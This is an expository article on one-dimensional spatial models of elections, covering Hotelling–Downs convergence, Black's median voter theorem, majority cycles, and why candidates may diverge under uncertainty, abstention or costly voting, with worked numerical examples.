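# One-Dimensional Spatial Models of Elections

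## The line, the voters and the counting of votes

A one-dimensional spatial model of elections is a mathematical model that places all political opinion on a single line, usually running from left to right. Each voter and candidate has a position on the line, and voters favour the candidates nearest to them. Economists and political scientists use these models to work out who wins when the candidates' positions are fixed, and which positions candidates would choose if they could move. The models leave out a great deal, including money, personality and party loyalty, but this keeps them simple enough that anyone can calculate an election result from a few numbers and check which assumption it depends on.

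### Origins

The words "left" and "right" come from the seating of the National Assembly during the French Revolution, according to Miller (2014) in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*. The mathematics began with the economist Harold Hotelling (1929), who imagined two shops selling the same good on a street. Customers are spread evenly along the street and pay to carry their purchases home. A seller who moves toward her rival keeps the customers behind her and wins some of those in between, so the two sellers end up close together. Hotelling added that distance could stand for any quality, such as the sourness of cider, and he applied the reasoning to American parties. The Democrats could move toward the Republican position on tariffs without losing committed free-traders, who would still find them the closer party. D'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse (1979), in *On Hotelling's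 "Stability in Competition"*, showed that the conclusion about shops does not follow from Hotelling's own assumptions, under which sellers also set prices. This does not undermine the electoral argument, because candidates don't set prices.

In a 1948 article, the Scottish economist Duncan Black considered a committee with an odd number of members voting on motions. He assumed that the motions could be arranged in a line so that each member's preference rises to a single peak and then falls, and proved that the motion at the middle peak beats every other motion in a two-way vote. Aldrich (2023), in *Duncan Black*, counts this account of single-peaked preferences among Black's most fundamental contributions. According to Igersheim (2025), in *Duncan Black and group decision-making*, Kenneth Arrow's 1951 book on social choice overshadowed Black's work, and American researchers helped to revive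 it from the 1960s onwards.

Anthony Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, combined Hotelling's line, which he numbered from 0 to 100, with voters who have the single-peaked preferences Black described and parties that want only the rewards of office. He also let the distribution of voters differ between societies. Hotelling had expected a varying density of customers to make no essential difference, but Downs argued that two parties might move toward each other or apart depending on where the voters are. Many authors now speak of the Hotelling–Downs model.

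### Ideal points and preferences

The line runs from 0 at the far left to 1 at the far right, an interval written [0,1]. These numbers are arbitrary, since shifting or stretching the whole line does not change which candidate is nearest to each voter.

A voter's **ideal point** is the position on the line that she likes best. Her preferences are **single-peaked** if, on each side of that point, she likes positions less the farther away they are. She therefore prefers the nearer of two candidates on the same side of her, but single-peakedness alone does not determine how she ranks two candidates on opposite sides. *The Moderating Effect of Instant Runoff Voting* (Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg, 2023) uses an example with candidates A at 0.2, B at 0.3, C at 0.4 and D at 0.85. A voter at 0.5 with single-peaked preferences must rank C above B and B above A. D is the only candidate on her right,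 so she may rank D anywhere from first to last.

This assumption is stronger than it sounds. Voters must agree on how the candidates line up, even if they disagree about everything else. With three candidates, nobody can rank the middle one last, as Osborne (1995) points out in *Spatial Models of Political Competition Under Plurality Rule*. With more candidates, a voter's last choice must still be the leftmost or the rightmost, and her next-to-last choice must be at one end of those who remain. There are two possibilities at each step until one candidate is left, so k candidates can be ranked in 2<sup>k−1</sup> ways. For five candidates this gives 16 rankings, the number that appears in *Bloc Voting on Single Peaked Preferences* (2026), out of the 120 that would be possible without the assumption.

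Most of the models go further and assume the **nearest-candidate rule** (technically, Euclidean preferences), under which a voter ranks candidates by their distance from her ideal point, nearest first. The voter at 0.5 is 0.1 away from C, 0.2 from B, 0.3 from A and 0.35 from D, so her ranking is C, B, A, D. Under this rule, a voter's ideal point determines her whole ballot.

In this example, single-peakedness allows eight rankings of the four candidates, and the nearest-candidate rule removes only the ranking B, C, D, A. Under that rule, a voter who prefers B to C must be to the left of 0.35, and a voter who prefers D to A must be to the right of 0.525, so nobody can do both. The rule has a larger effect on how many voters hold each ranking. Osborne treats the symmetry as a convenience, because the main result for two candidates still holds when voters weigh left and right unequally, provided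 the imbalance is limited across the electorate.

### The voter distribution and its median

The **voter distribution** describes how ideal points are spread along the line. F(x) is the share of voters at or to the left of x, so it rises from 0 to 1 as x moves right. Its slope is the density, f(x), which is high where many voters are close together. The share of voters between a and b is F(b) − F(a), which equals the area under the density between those points.

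In the simplest case voters are spread uniformly over [0,1], so F(x) = x and the share of voters on any interval equals its length. Other models use a bell curve, or a curve with two humps to represent a polarized electorate. *Bloc Voting on Single Peaked Preferences* has one model of each kind, and its two-humped curve is an equal mixture of bell curves centred at −1 and 1. Theorists often idealize the electorate as a continuum, in which a single ballot has no weight. Voters exactly halfway between two candidates then make no difference to the count.

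The **median voter** is at the point m where F(m) = 1/2, with half the electorate on each side of her. If voters are distributed uniformly from 0 to 1, m is 1/2. If there is a gap in the middle of the electorate, there can be more than one median. For example, if half the voters lie between 0 and 0.3 and half between 0.7 and 1, every point from 0.3 to 0.7 splits them equally. Osborne rules this out by assuming that the voters occupy one unbroken stretch of the line.

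### From positions to votes

Under **plurality voting**, each voter names one candidate, and the candidate with the most votes wins. Suppose that everyone votes and that each voter sincerely names the candidate she likes best. The boundary between two neighbouring candidates' support then depends on their positions on the line.

Let two neighbouring candidates stand at x and y, with x to the left of y. A voter at a point t between them is at distance t − x from one and y − t from the other. She prefers the candidate at x when t − x is smaller than y − t, which means when t is smaller than (x + y)/2. The boundary is therefore the midpoint, wherever the voters happen to be. Number the candidates from left to right as x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub> and so on, and candidate i's share of the vote is

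$$v_i = F\left(\frac{x_i + x_{i+1}}{2}\right) - F\left(\frac{x_{i-1} + x_i}{2}\right).$$

A candidate's vote share is F at her right-hand midpoint minus F at her left-hand midpoint. The second term is 0 for the leftmost candidate, who has no left-hand neighbour, and the first term is 1 for the rightmost. Candidates at the same position split their combined votes equally.

With uniform voters the four candidates divide the line as follows.

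| Candidate | Position | Voters won | Share of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 to 0.25 | 25% |
| B | 0.3 | 0.25 to 0.35 | 10% |
| C | 0.4 | 0.35 to 0.625 | 27.5% |
| D | 0.85 | 0.625 to 1 | 37.5% |

D wins despite being the farthest from the median voter. A, B and C together have 62.5 percent of the vote but split it three ways, while D has no competitor on the right.

By the same formula, with uniform voters, a candidate with neighbours on both sides gets a share equal to half the distance between them, wherever she stands in that interval. B would therefore get 10 percent anywhere between A and C. Her position affects only how the remaining votes are split between A and C.

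Sincere voting and full turnout are both restrictive assumptions. Supporters of B, who has 10 percent, might well vote for another candidate, and voters who find all the candidates distant, or two of them alike, might stay home. In *Costly Voting in the Hotelling-Downs Model* (2026), the classical result for two candidates fails because voters can choose whether to vote. The result still holds when voters care about both candidates' positions, not just the nearer one's, as long as everyone votes.

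### Moderate and extreme

Calling D "extreme" is uncontroversial when voters are uniformly distributed, but in a lopsided electorate the word can have several meanings, and authors do not all use the same one.

Tomlinson and colleagues call a candidate more extreme the closer she is to either end of the line. *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (2026) describes a model that places American voters on a line from −0.5 to 0.5 and divides it into five equal bins, starting with "extreme left" and "moderate left". Both define extremeness by distance from the middle of the line, so a position can be both extreme and popular. In the American model it often is, because the bins labelled extreme hold much of the electorate in a typical state.

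One alternative is to measure a candidate's distance from the median voter. Another is to count the share of voters between the candidate and the median. The three measures all give different results in an example with the same four candidates but a different electorate. Half the voters are now spread evenly between 0 and 0.28, and the other half evenly between 0.28 and 1, so the median voter is at 0.28.

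| Candidate | Distance from the middle of the line | Distance from the median voter | Voters between candidate and median |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.2) | 0.30 | 0.08 | 14.3% |
| B (0.3) | 0.20 | 0.02 | 1.4% |
| C (0.4) | 0.10 | 0.12 | 8.3% |
| D (0.85) | 0.35 | 0.57 | 39.6% |

C is the most moderate candidate by distance from the middle of the line, but B is the most moderate by distance from the median voter, and C falls behind A. C is ahead of A again if we count the voters between each candidate and the median. A is closer to the median than C, but more voters lie in between because the electorate is dense to the left of 0.28 and thin to the right. D is last on all three measures. The vote shares also change, with the same formula giving A 44.6 percent, B 10.2, C 19.1 and D 26.0, so A wins instead of D.

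Counting voters is useful because relabelling every position x as F(x) makes any electorate uniform, with its median at 1/2. Tomlinson and colleagues note that their results for uniform voters therefore carry over to every distribution, provided voters judge candidates by how many people stand in between. This assumption about preferences differs from assuming that voters prefer the candidate at the shortest plain distance. In the lopsided electorate, a voter at 0.246 is nearer to A in plain distance, but fewer voters stand between her and B, so she would prefer B if she judged by counting voters.

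In this report, "moderate" means closer to the median voter and "extreme" means farther from the median voter. This is the most useful definition for comparing election results because the median position wins two-way votes. When voters are distributed symmetrically over [0,1], the median is at 1/2, so distance from the median equals distance from the middle of the line.

### Other ways to count, and candidates who move

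Plurality voting uses only first choices, while **instant-runoff voting**, which Americans usually call ranked choice voting, uses whole rankings. Officials eliminate the candidate with the fewest first choices, pass each of those ballots to the next candidate on it, and repeat until one candidate remains.

A **Condorcet winner**, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician, is a candidate who beats every other candidate in a two-way majority vote. Such a candidate can still lose an election. In the example with uniform voters, C is the Condorcet winner because C would take 70 percent of the vote against A alone (everyone to the right of 0.3), 65 percent against B alone, and 62.5 percent against D alone, yet plurality voting elects D. When preferences have no common line behind them, there may be no Condorcet winner, since a majority can prefer one candidate to a second, the second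 to a third, and the third to the first, a cycle that cannot occur when preferences are single-peaked.

The models so far have held candidates' positions fixed. Tomlinson and colleagues do this so that their results do not depend on how skilled politicians are at choosing positions. In the tradition of Hotelling and Downs, candidates choose their positions. Osborne lists the assumptions of the standard version: the number of candidates is fixed, the candidates choose positions at the same time, they know exactly where the voters are, and they care only about the result, preferring a win to a tie and a tie to a loss.

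The usual solution to such a game is a **Nash equilibrium**, a set of choices from which no candidate gains by changing only her own. The four positions in the example are not an equilibrium. If C moves from 0.4 to 0.7 while the others stay put, she still stands between B and D, so her share remains 27.5 percent. D drops to 22.5 percent, B rises to 25, A stays at 25, and C wins. The move makes C less moderate, 0.2 from the median voter instead of 0.1.

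## Why the median position wins between two candidates

Political scientists use the name "median voter theorem" for two different results. Miller uses it for Duncan Black's result, in which people vote on a fixed set of options and strategy plays no part. Hindmoor, in *Anthony Downs and the Spatial Theory of Party Competition*, uses it for the claim, which textbooks link to Downs, that two competing parties will both move to the median voter's position. This Hotelling–Downs result adds candidates who choose their positions. It needs several more assumptions, so it can fail in elections where Black's theorem still holds.

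### Black's theorem

Suppose an odd number of voters, all with single-peaked preferences, compare options two at a time by majority vote. Black's theorem is that the median voter's ideal point, m, beats every other point on the line.

To prove this, suppose y is any option to the right of m. Every voter whose ideal point is at m or to its left prefers m to y, because options get worse for her as they move right from her ideal point. These voters are a majority. With nine voters, for example, the median voter is fifth from the left, so she and the four voters to her left give m five votes. If y is to the left of m, she and the four voters to her right do the same. The proof holds even if voters don't weigh left and right equally, and even if everyone on y's side of m votes for y.

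With an odd number of voters, there is always one person in the middle. With four voters at 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, no option beats any point from 0.4 to 0.6, but these points tie with each other, so none of them is a Condorcet winner. Requiring more than a simple majority can also leave a range of points undefeated. If nine voters are at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and any change needs six votes, Miller's general result implies that no point from 0.4 to 0.6 can be defeated. A policy at 0.6 would stay in place even though five of the nine voters would prefer 0.5.

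Real elections offer only a few candidates, and there may be none at m. Under the nearest-candidate rule, the candidate nearest to m still beats each of the others in a two-way vote. If x is to the left of y and nearer to m, the midpoint between them is to the right of m. Everyone to the left of that midpoint votes for x, including the median voter and the entire left half of the electorate. So x beats y exactly when the median voter prefers x, and the other voters, as Miller puts it, "in effect disappear from view". For example, a voter could move from 0.6 to 0.9 without changing the winner of any two-way vote.

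In the earlier example with uniform voters and candidates at 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.85, C is the Condorcet winner because 0.4 is the position nearest the median, 0.5. The other two-way votes also follow the median voter's ranking, which is C, B, A, D. B beats A with 75% of the vote and D with 57.5%, and A beats D with 52.5%. D wins the plurality election even though it would lose a two-way vote against any of the other three candidates.

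This version of the theorem needs something close to the nearest-candidate rule. Suppose there are three voters at 0.45, 0.5 and 0.9 and two candidates at 0.4 and 0.7. The median voter prefers the candidate at 0.4. But the voter at 0.45 could have single-peaked preferences and still prefer 0.7, if she dislikes moves to the left far more than moves to the right. The candidate at 0.7 would then win by two votes to one. Black's theorem remains true if we order the voters' favourites among the available candidates instead of their ideal points. Here those favourites are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.7, so the median is 0.7.

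### Cycles without a common line

Majority preferences can cycle when individual preferences are not single-peaked. Suppose three councillors must choose between no swimming pool, a small one and a large one for their town.

| Councillor | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Small | Large |
| 2 | Small | Large | None |
| 3 | Large | None | Small |

The third councillor thinks a small pool would be a waste of money and wants the town to build a large one or none at all. If we arrange the options by size, her preferences have a peak at each end. Councillors 1 and 3 prefer no pool to a small one, 1 and 2 prefer a small pool to a large one, and 2 and 3 prefer a large pool to none, so every option loses to another by two votes to one.

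The order of voting then decides the result. If the council first votes between no pool and a small one, no pool wins and then loses to the large pool. If it starts with small against large, the small pool wins and then loses to no pool. If it starts with large against none, the large pool wins and then loses to the small one. A chair who knows the three rankings can therefore get any of the three results by choosing the order of the votes.

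Rearranging the options doesn't help, because each of them is somebody's last choice and one of them has to go in the middle. Single-peakedness rules this out, but so does a broader condition. The Stanford lecture slides *Voting Theory and Fair Division* give it, from a 1966 article by the economist Amartya Sen. With an odd number of voters, it is enough that every set of three candidates includes one whom nobody ranks first, one whom nobody ranks second, or one whom nobody ranks last. Single-peaked preferences meet this condition because nobody ranks the middle candidate last. The swimming pool example fails it because each option appears once in every column.

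A second policy dimension usually removes the unbeatable position, even if every voter prefers the nearest option. Suppose three voters are at the corners of a triangle, with taxes on one axis and immigration on the other. Any proposal lies off the line through at least one pair of voters. Moving it directly toward that line brings it closer to both of them, so the change passes by two votes to one, and the new proposal can be beaten in the same way. Charles Plott's theorem of 1967, which Miller sets out, identifies the exception. If no two voters share an ideal point, a proposal is unbeatable only when one voter is exactly there and the others form pairs on directly opposite sides of it. The voters on either side of the median always balance on a line, because it has only two directions, but on a plane a slight move by one voter can upset the balance. McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar (1980)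 extended Plott's condition to a continuum of voters in *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions*, and it remains very restrictive. McKelvey (1979) proved in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* that without an unbeatable point, cycles generally spread over virtually the whole space. A suitable series of majority votes can then lead from almost any policy to almost any other, including policies that are worse for everyone.

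Such a series may be hard to arrange in practice. Miller measures how far an electorate is from perfect balance by the smallest circle that touches every line dividing the voters in half. One vote can move policy farther from the circle's centre by at most twice its radius. If the circle is small, reaching a distant policy takes many votes, and the proposals must jump back and forth across the space. Feld, Grofman and Miller, in *Limits on Agenda Control*, therefore expect plausible sequences of votes to end at a central policy. Requiring more than a simple majority can also restore stability. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, gave conditions under which no proposal can defeat the mean voter's favourite if a change requires 64 percent of the vote.

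### Two candidates who choose where to stand

Suppose two candidates who care only about winning choose positions on a single line at the same time, and each voter votes for the nearest candidate. The only Nash equilibrium is for both candidates to choose the median position, m. Osborne gives a short proof.

Neither candidate loses in equilibrium, because a losing candidate could copy her rival's position and tie. The candidates must therefore tie. If they tie but are not both at the median position m, then neither is at m, since a candidate there would beat a rival anywhere else. Either one could then move to m and win outright, so these positions are not an equilibrium. The only remaining possibility is that both candidates are at m, which is an equilibrium because a candidate who moves away loses.

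If voters are spread evenly from 0 to 1, for example, candidates at 0.3 and 0.7 get half the votes each. If the left candidate moves to 0.5, the boundary between their supporters shifts from 0.5 to 0.6 and she wins with 60 percent. Her rival's best reply is to move to 0.5 as well.

Hindmoor describes the process as leapfrogging. If one party stands to the left of the median, the other can win by standing just to that party's right, and the parties keep jumping over each other until they reach the median. The proof does not depend on this process, and a candidate doesn't need to guess where her rival will go. At the median, m, she wins if her rival is anywhere else and ties if her rival is also there, whereas at any other position she would lose to a rival at m.

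Black's theorem makes the median position, m, a safe choice. Osborne points out that two candidates at the same position are in equilibrium if and only if no other position beats it in a majority vote. When positions lie on a plane instead of a line, there is usually no such position, so there is usually no equilibrium unless candidates choose their positions at random.

Grofman (2004), in *Downs and Two-Party Convergence*, lists fifteen assumptions behind the prediction that two parties will converge. Besides the single line and the candidates' desire for office, the proof relies on these:

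- Everyone votes. A candidate who moves toward her rival keeps all the voters behind her, however far away from them she is now.
- Voting is sincere.
- Both candidates know the voter distribution, or at least where its median is.
- Promises are binding. Voters believe that the winner will carry out the position she announced, so a candidate can move to m without anyone doubting her.
- Nobody else can enter. If both candidates are at 0.5 and voters are uniform, a newcomer at 0.51 would get 49.5 percent and leave them with 25.25 percent each.

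Sincere voting is the least demanding of these assumptions when there are only two candidates, because a voter can never gain by voting for the candidate she likes less. But Osborne notes that once a candidate leads by at least two votes, no single voter can change the winner, so even an election in which everyone votes for the wrong candidate is a Nash equilibrium among the voters. Ruling out votes that can only do harm removes these equilibria, and both candidates choose the median again.

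### Why the shape of the electorate drops out

The proof uses the voter distribution only to find the median, m. Consider two electorates that both have a median of 0.5, with voters spread evenly within each part of the line.

| Part of the line | One-peaked electorate | Two-peaked electorate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 10% | 45% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 80% | 10% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 10% | 45% |

Candidates at 0.2 and 0.8 tie in both electorates. If the left candidate moves to 0.5, the boundary between their voters shifts to 0.65. She then gets 80 percent of the vote in the one-peaked electorate and 53.75 percent in the two-peaked one. She wins in both, and because she cares only about winning, the large difference in margin does not affect her choice.

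In the two-peaked electorate, a candidate at the 0.2 peak gains votes by moving toward the centre. She keeps the voters around 0.2 because her rival at 0.8 is still farther away from them, and the few voters in the middle are the only ones she can gain. Both candidates therefore end up at 0.5, even though only a tenth of the electorate is within 0.2 of that position.

If everyone votes, Hotelling was right that an uneven spread of voters along the line makes no essential difference. The two candidates still converge, but on the median voter's position, which may be far from the middle of the line. Downs reached a different conclusion about two-peaked electorates because he assumed that extremists might stay home if the parties became too similar.

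### Changing the rules and the candidates' aims

Osborne relaxes the assumptions one at a time in his survey. Both candidates still choose the median, m, when they move in a fixed order or whenever they wish. If one candidate must choose first, any position except m allows the other to win, so she chooses m, and her rival can do no better than to choose m too.

The result also extends to a legislature if each party must take the same position in every district and its candidates care most about winning a majority of seats. Both parties then choose the median of the district medians. If three districts have medians at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8, both parties choose 0.3. The reasoning is the same as in Black's theorem, with districts in place of voters. A party that moves right of 0.3 loses the districts at 0.2 and 0.3, and one that moves left loses those at 0.3 and 0.8. The median of the district medians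 can differ from the median of the whole electorate.

Suppose instead that the candidates are policy-motivated, meaning that each has an ideal point and cares only about how close the winner's policy is to it, not about winning itself. If their ideal points are on opposite sides of a known median m, both candidates, surprisingly, still choose m rather than staying near their own ideal points.

The two candidates are called left and right after their ideal points. Suppose first that the winning policy is certain and lies to the left of m. The right candidate prefers m, which is closer to her ideal point, and can make it the winning policy by moving there. This is true whether she is currently losing, winning, or tied with her rival at the same position. If the winning policy is to the right of m, the left candidate can do the same.

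The remaining possibility is a tie between two different positions, which must be equally far from m on opposite sides, at m − d and m + d. Each policy then has a one-half chance of winning. The left candidate prefers m − d to m + d. If she moves slightly closer to m, she wins for certain and removes the risk of m + d, while giving up almost nothing in policy. A tie at different positions is therefore not an equilibrium. When both candidates are at m, a candidate who moves away loses and the policy remains m, so neither can do better.

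Suppose the candidates' ideal points are 0.2 and 0.9 and the median is 0.5. If both run at their ideal points, the left candidate wins, because 0.2 is closer to 0.5 than 0.9 is. The right candidate could move to 0.79, just close enough to the median to beat 0.2. The left candidate would then have reason to move to 0.22, and so on. With each step, a candidate gives up very little in policy and turns certain defeat into certain victory. If nobody knew exactly where the median was, a small step would change the odds only slightly, and the candidates could remain apart.

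The argument that competition brings policy to the median, m, requires the candidates' ideal points to be on opposite sides of m. Suppose instead that they are at 0.2 and 0.4, with the median still at 0.5. The candidate who wants 0.4 can stand there and win, because her rival could defeat her only by moving to the right of 0.4, which would produce a policy the rival likes even less. Both candidates taking the same position anywhere from 0.4 to 0.5 is also an equilibrium.

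Osborne concludes that the incentive for two candidates to take similar positions is "rather robust", while Grofman argues that dropping almost any of the fifteen assumptions is likely to produce some divergence. They disagree partly because Osborne asks whether candidates are drawn together and Grofman asks whether they end up in the same place. Policy motivation is a clear exception to Grofman's generalization. On its own, it does not separate candidates whose preferred policies lie on opposite sides of a known median. Divergence also requires something else, such as uncertainty about the voters.

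### The median is not always best, and does not always win

Neither result shows that the median policy is best for voters as a whole, which depends on how much a voter loses as policy moves away from her preferred position. If her loss equals the distance, the median minimizes the total loss. If it equals the square of the distance, so that large disagreements count for much more than small ones, Osborne notes that the best policy is the mean of the voters' preferred positions.

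The median and mean can be far apart. In the earlier lopsided electorate, the median is 0.28 and the mean is 0.39. The median beats the mean in a two-way vote with about 54 percent, yet if losses grow with the square of the distance, the average loss is about 14 percent higher at the median. This can happen because a majority vote counts how many people prefer each policy and ignores how strongly they feel.

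Hotelling thought convergence was bad for the public, at least for shops. Two sellers on a street would serve customers best at one quarter and three quarters of the way along, where nobody would travel more than a quarter of its length. This argument does not carry over to elections, because every voter gets the winner's policy, even if the other candidate's was nearer. If voters are spread uniformly from 0 to 1, their average distance to a policy at 0.5 is 0.25. If the candidates stood at 0.25 and 0.75 instead, the average distance to the winning policy would be 0.3125 whoever won. Convergence leaves voters with less choice, but in this case it gives them a policy that is closer on average.

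Neither result implies that the candidate nearest to the median wins a plurality election with three or more candidates. Black's theorem is about two-way votes, whereas voters in these elections choose among all the candidates at once. In the four-candidate example, C loses to D, but C would win if A and B withdrew and the voters and remaining candidates kept their positions.

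## Why two candidates may still stand apart

Candidates with opposing policy aims may stay apart if they do not know exactly where the median voter will be. Candidates may also stay apart if voters can stay home, if one candidate has a personal advantage, or if a third candidate might enter.

### Policy aims and an uncertain median

Donald Wittman, Randall Calvert and John Roemer developed the theory of policy-motivated candidates who are unsure how the electorate will vote. De Donder and Gallego (2017) survey their results in *Electoral Competition and Party Positioning*. The central result is that such candidates never choose the same position in equilibrium if their policy preferences differ.

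Suppose the left candidate's ideal point is 0 and the right candidate's is 1. Each candidate's loss is the distance from her ideal point to the winner's position, and neither values holding office itself. Both believe that the median is equally likely to be anywhere from 1/2 − a to 1/2 + a, where a is at most 1/2.

Let the left candidate stand at x and the right candidate at y, with x to the left of y. The left candidate wins if the median turns out to be to the left of their midpoint, (x + y)/2. As long as the midpoint is within the range of possible medians, her chance of winning is

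$$P = \frac{\frac{x+y}{2} - \left(\frac{1}{2} - a\right)}{2a} = \frac{x + y - 1 + 2a}{4a}.$$

Policy is y if the left candidate loses and x if she wins, so winning is worth y − x to her. She therefore maximizes P(y − x). Moving right raises P but makes winning less valuable. The derivative of (x + y − 1 + 2a)(y − x) with respect to x is 1 − 2a − 2x, which is zero at x = 1/2 − a, whatever the rival's position. By the same reasoning the right candidate stands at 1/2 + a, so the gap between them is 2a.

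With a = 0.1, for example, the candidates stand at 0.4 and 0.6 and each wins half the time, so the average policy is 0.5. If the left candidate moves to 0.45, her chance of winning rises to 62.5 percent, but the average policy becomes 0.506, slightly worse for her. If she moves to 0.35 instead, her chance falls to 37.5 percent and the average policy is again 0.506. As a shrinks to zero, both positions approach 1/2. Calvert and Roemer proved that equilibria on a line approach the median in this way under much more general assumptions.

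Uncertainty does not separate candidates who only want to win. In this example they both stand at 1/2, because a candidate there wins at least half the time against a rival anywhere else. Candidates who care about both winning and policy fall in between. If office is worth w to each candidate, in the same units as policy, the left candidate maximizes P(y − x + w) and stands at 1/2 − a + w/2. The gap between the candidates is 2a − w, and it disappears once w reaches 2a. With a = 0.1 and w = 0.1, the candidates stand at 0.45 and 0.55.

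In Roemer's model, the mixed motives come from factions within each party instead. "Opportunists", who want to win, bargain with "militants", who care about the platform. If the two factions have equal bargaining power, the party maximizes the same product as the policy-motivated candidate above, so the parties stand at 0.4 and 0.6. If opportunists hold three quarters of the bargaining power in both parties, the same calculation gives 0.467 and 0.533.

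The gap between the candidates also depends on how much they dislike policies far from their own ideal. If each candidate's loss equals the square of the distance between that ideal and the winner's policy, each will concede more on policy to avoid the other's victory. With a = 0.1, they stand at about 0.417 and 0.583.

The plausible size of a depends on what the candidates are unsure about. In one of Roemer's versions, they know everyone's preferences but not who will vote, which may depend on the weather. In another, they can predict the vote only to within a margin of error, as with an opinion poll. If voters are spread uniformly along the line and the error is at most three percentage points either way, the chance of winning has the same formula as above with a = 0.03. The candidates then stand at 0.47 and 0.53, close together even though their ideal points are at opposite ends of the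 line.

The same polling error keeps the candidates further apart when there are fewer voters in the middle. In the one-peaked electorate from the previous section, 80 percent of voters were between 0.3 and 0.7, and in the two-peaked one only 10 percent were. An error of three points puts the candidates at 0.485 and 0.515 in the first electorate, but at 0.38 and 0.62 in the second, because the boundary between the candidates has to move further to change the vote by three points. The shape of the electorate therefore affects where candidates stand even if everyone votes.

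These models do not always have an equilibrium. Roemer proved that one exists on a line if the distribution of the median is log-concave, as uniform and bell-shaped distributions are, but he found no satisfactory general theorem. Ball points out that a candidate who also values office may do best right next to her rival, on the side with more voters. A small move by the rival can then make her jump from a distant position to an adjacent one, so there may be no pair of positions from which neither candidate wants to move.

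### Extreme voters who stay home

Downs expected some parties to stay apart even if they cared only about winning. If a left-wing party moves to the centre, voters on the far left may see little difference between it and its rival. Downs argued that they might then refuse to vote, partly to warn the party not to take them for granted in future elections. A party that moves towards the centre could therefore lose some of the voters on its own side.

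How many votes she loses this way depends on how many voters are at her end of the spectrum. We can return to the one-peaked and two-peaked electorates, with the left candidate moving from 0.2 to 0.5 while her rival stays at 0.8. As a crude version of Downs's argument, we assume that people stay home if both candidates are more than 0.2 away from them.

| Left candidate's vote against her rival's | One-peaked electorate | Two-peaked electorate |
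|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes | 80% to 20% | 53.75% to 46.25% |
| Distant voters stay home | 70% to 20% | 8.75% to 46.25% |

She still wins easily in the one-peaked electorate, where she loses a tenth of the voters, from her far left, but in the two-peaked electorate she loses the 45 percent around the left-hand peak and gains only a few voters in the middle. Downs therefore expected parties to converge when most voters are in the centre and to stay near the peaks when there are two.

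The argument works only if extreme voters are the ones who stay home, which depends on how their losses grow with distance. Suppose the candidates stand at 0.4 and 0.6. A voter's stake in the election is the difference between her losses under the two candidates.

| Loss equals | Stake of a voter at 0 | Stake of a voter at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Square of distance | 0.20 | 0.04 |
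| Square root of distance | 0.14 | 0.45 |

The units differ between rows, so values can be compared only within a row. If losses equal the distance, the extremist and the moderate care equally about who wins. If losses equal the square of the distance, the extremist cares five times as much and has more reason to vote. The extremist has less reason to vote only in the last row, where voters hardly distinguish between two distant policies. Valasek, who put Downs's reasoning into a formal model, found that concern about turnout can cancel or outweigh candidates' incentive to move to the centre, but that the result is sensitive to how losses grow with distance. With losses like those in the last row, it also depends on the distribution of voters.

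### Costly voting

Guy Wolf and Reshef Meir's *Costly Voting in the Hotelling-Downs Model* (September 2026) gives another way for candidates to end up apart. A voter's loss from a candidate equals the distance between them, so her stake in the election is how much nearer one candidate is than the other. She votes if her stake is at least as large as her personal cost of voting. If costs are uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, 30 percent of people with a stake of 0.3 vote. Each candidate tries to maximize her votes, which is not quite the same as trying to beat her rival.

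Suppose the voters are also uniformly distributed, with the left candidate at x and the right candidate at y. Every voter to the left of x, on the left candidate's flank, has the same stake, y − x, because the right candidate is that much farther away than the left one. Between x and the midpoint, the stake falls steadily from y − x to zero. The left candidate therefore gets x(y − x) votes from her flank and (y − x)²/4 from the middle.

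Now let her take a small step ε to the right:

- **On the flank**, the stake falls by ε, because the candidates are closer together. There are x voters on the flank, so she loses xε votes.
- **In the middle**, she is nearer to her supporters, and their stake rises by ε. There are (y − x)/2 of them, so she gains ε(y − x)/2 votes.

The left candidate has no reason to move when the gain equals the loss, which happens at x = (y − x)/2. By symmetry, the right candidate's condition is 1 − y = (y − x)/2. Each flank is then half as wide as the gap between the candidates, so the gap takes up half the line and the candidates stand at 1/4 and 3/4. Half of the voters on the flanks turn out, but a quarter of those between the candidates do, so total turnout is 37.5 percent.

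Neither candidate would gain by moving to the other side of her rival, where she could get about 2 percent of the electorate instead of 18.75 percent. The candidates also can't both stay at 1/2. Nobody would vote because their positions would be identical, so either candidate could get some votes by moving away from the centre.

In this model, most abstainers are in the centre, midway between the candidates. The extremists Downs described turn out at the highest rate. The candidates stay apart because a candidate who moved toward the centre would make everyone on their own flank less eager to vote.

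#### Other electorates

If costs are uniform but voters are not, the same balance applies to numbers of voters instead of lengths. Each candidate must have as many voters on her flank as between her and the midpoint, so half the electorate lies between the two candidates. In a symmetric electorate they stand at the first and third quartiles, with a quarter of the voters to the left of one and a quarter to the right of the other.

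Wolf and Meir compare two symmetric electorates, each three times as dense at its densest point as at its thinnest. When voters crowd toward the middle, the candidates stand at the quartiles, about 0.32 and 0.68. When voters crowd toward the ends, the quartiles are at about 0.18 and 0.82, so the candidates are nearly twice as far apart. With full turnout, the candidates would stand at 0.5 in both electorates.

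The proof that the quartiles are an equilibrium requires the densest part of the electorate to be at most four times as dense as the sparsest. This rules out cases where a candidate might do better with a long move inward than with a short one. As she moves inward, her flank grows at a rate that depends on the density of voters where she stands, while the midpoint moves half as fast into voters of a different density. If the voters at the midpoint are more than four times as dense as those around her, each further step may benefit her more than the last.

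The condition is sufficient but not necessary for an equilibrium. In one lopsided electorate that violates it, Wolf and Meir found by computation that positions of about 0.15 and 0.41 are an equilibrium, with 29 percent of voters to the left of one candidate and 21 percent to the right of the other. Wolf and Meir do not know whether every electorate has an equilibrium when costs are uniform. Some symmetric electorates have lopsided equilibria in addition to the one at the quartiles.

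#### Why low turnout does not drive the result

In this model, low turnout does not by itself move candidates apart. Suppose half of all voters, chosen at random, never vote, however much is at stake. For every pair of positions, each candidate then gets half as many votes as before. The position that gave a candidate the most votes before still does, so neither candidate moves.

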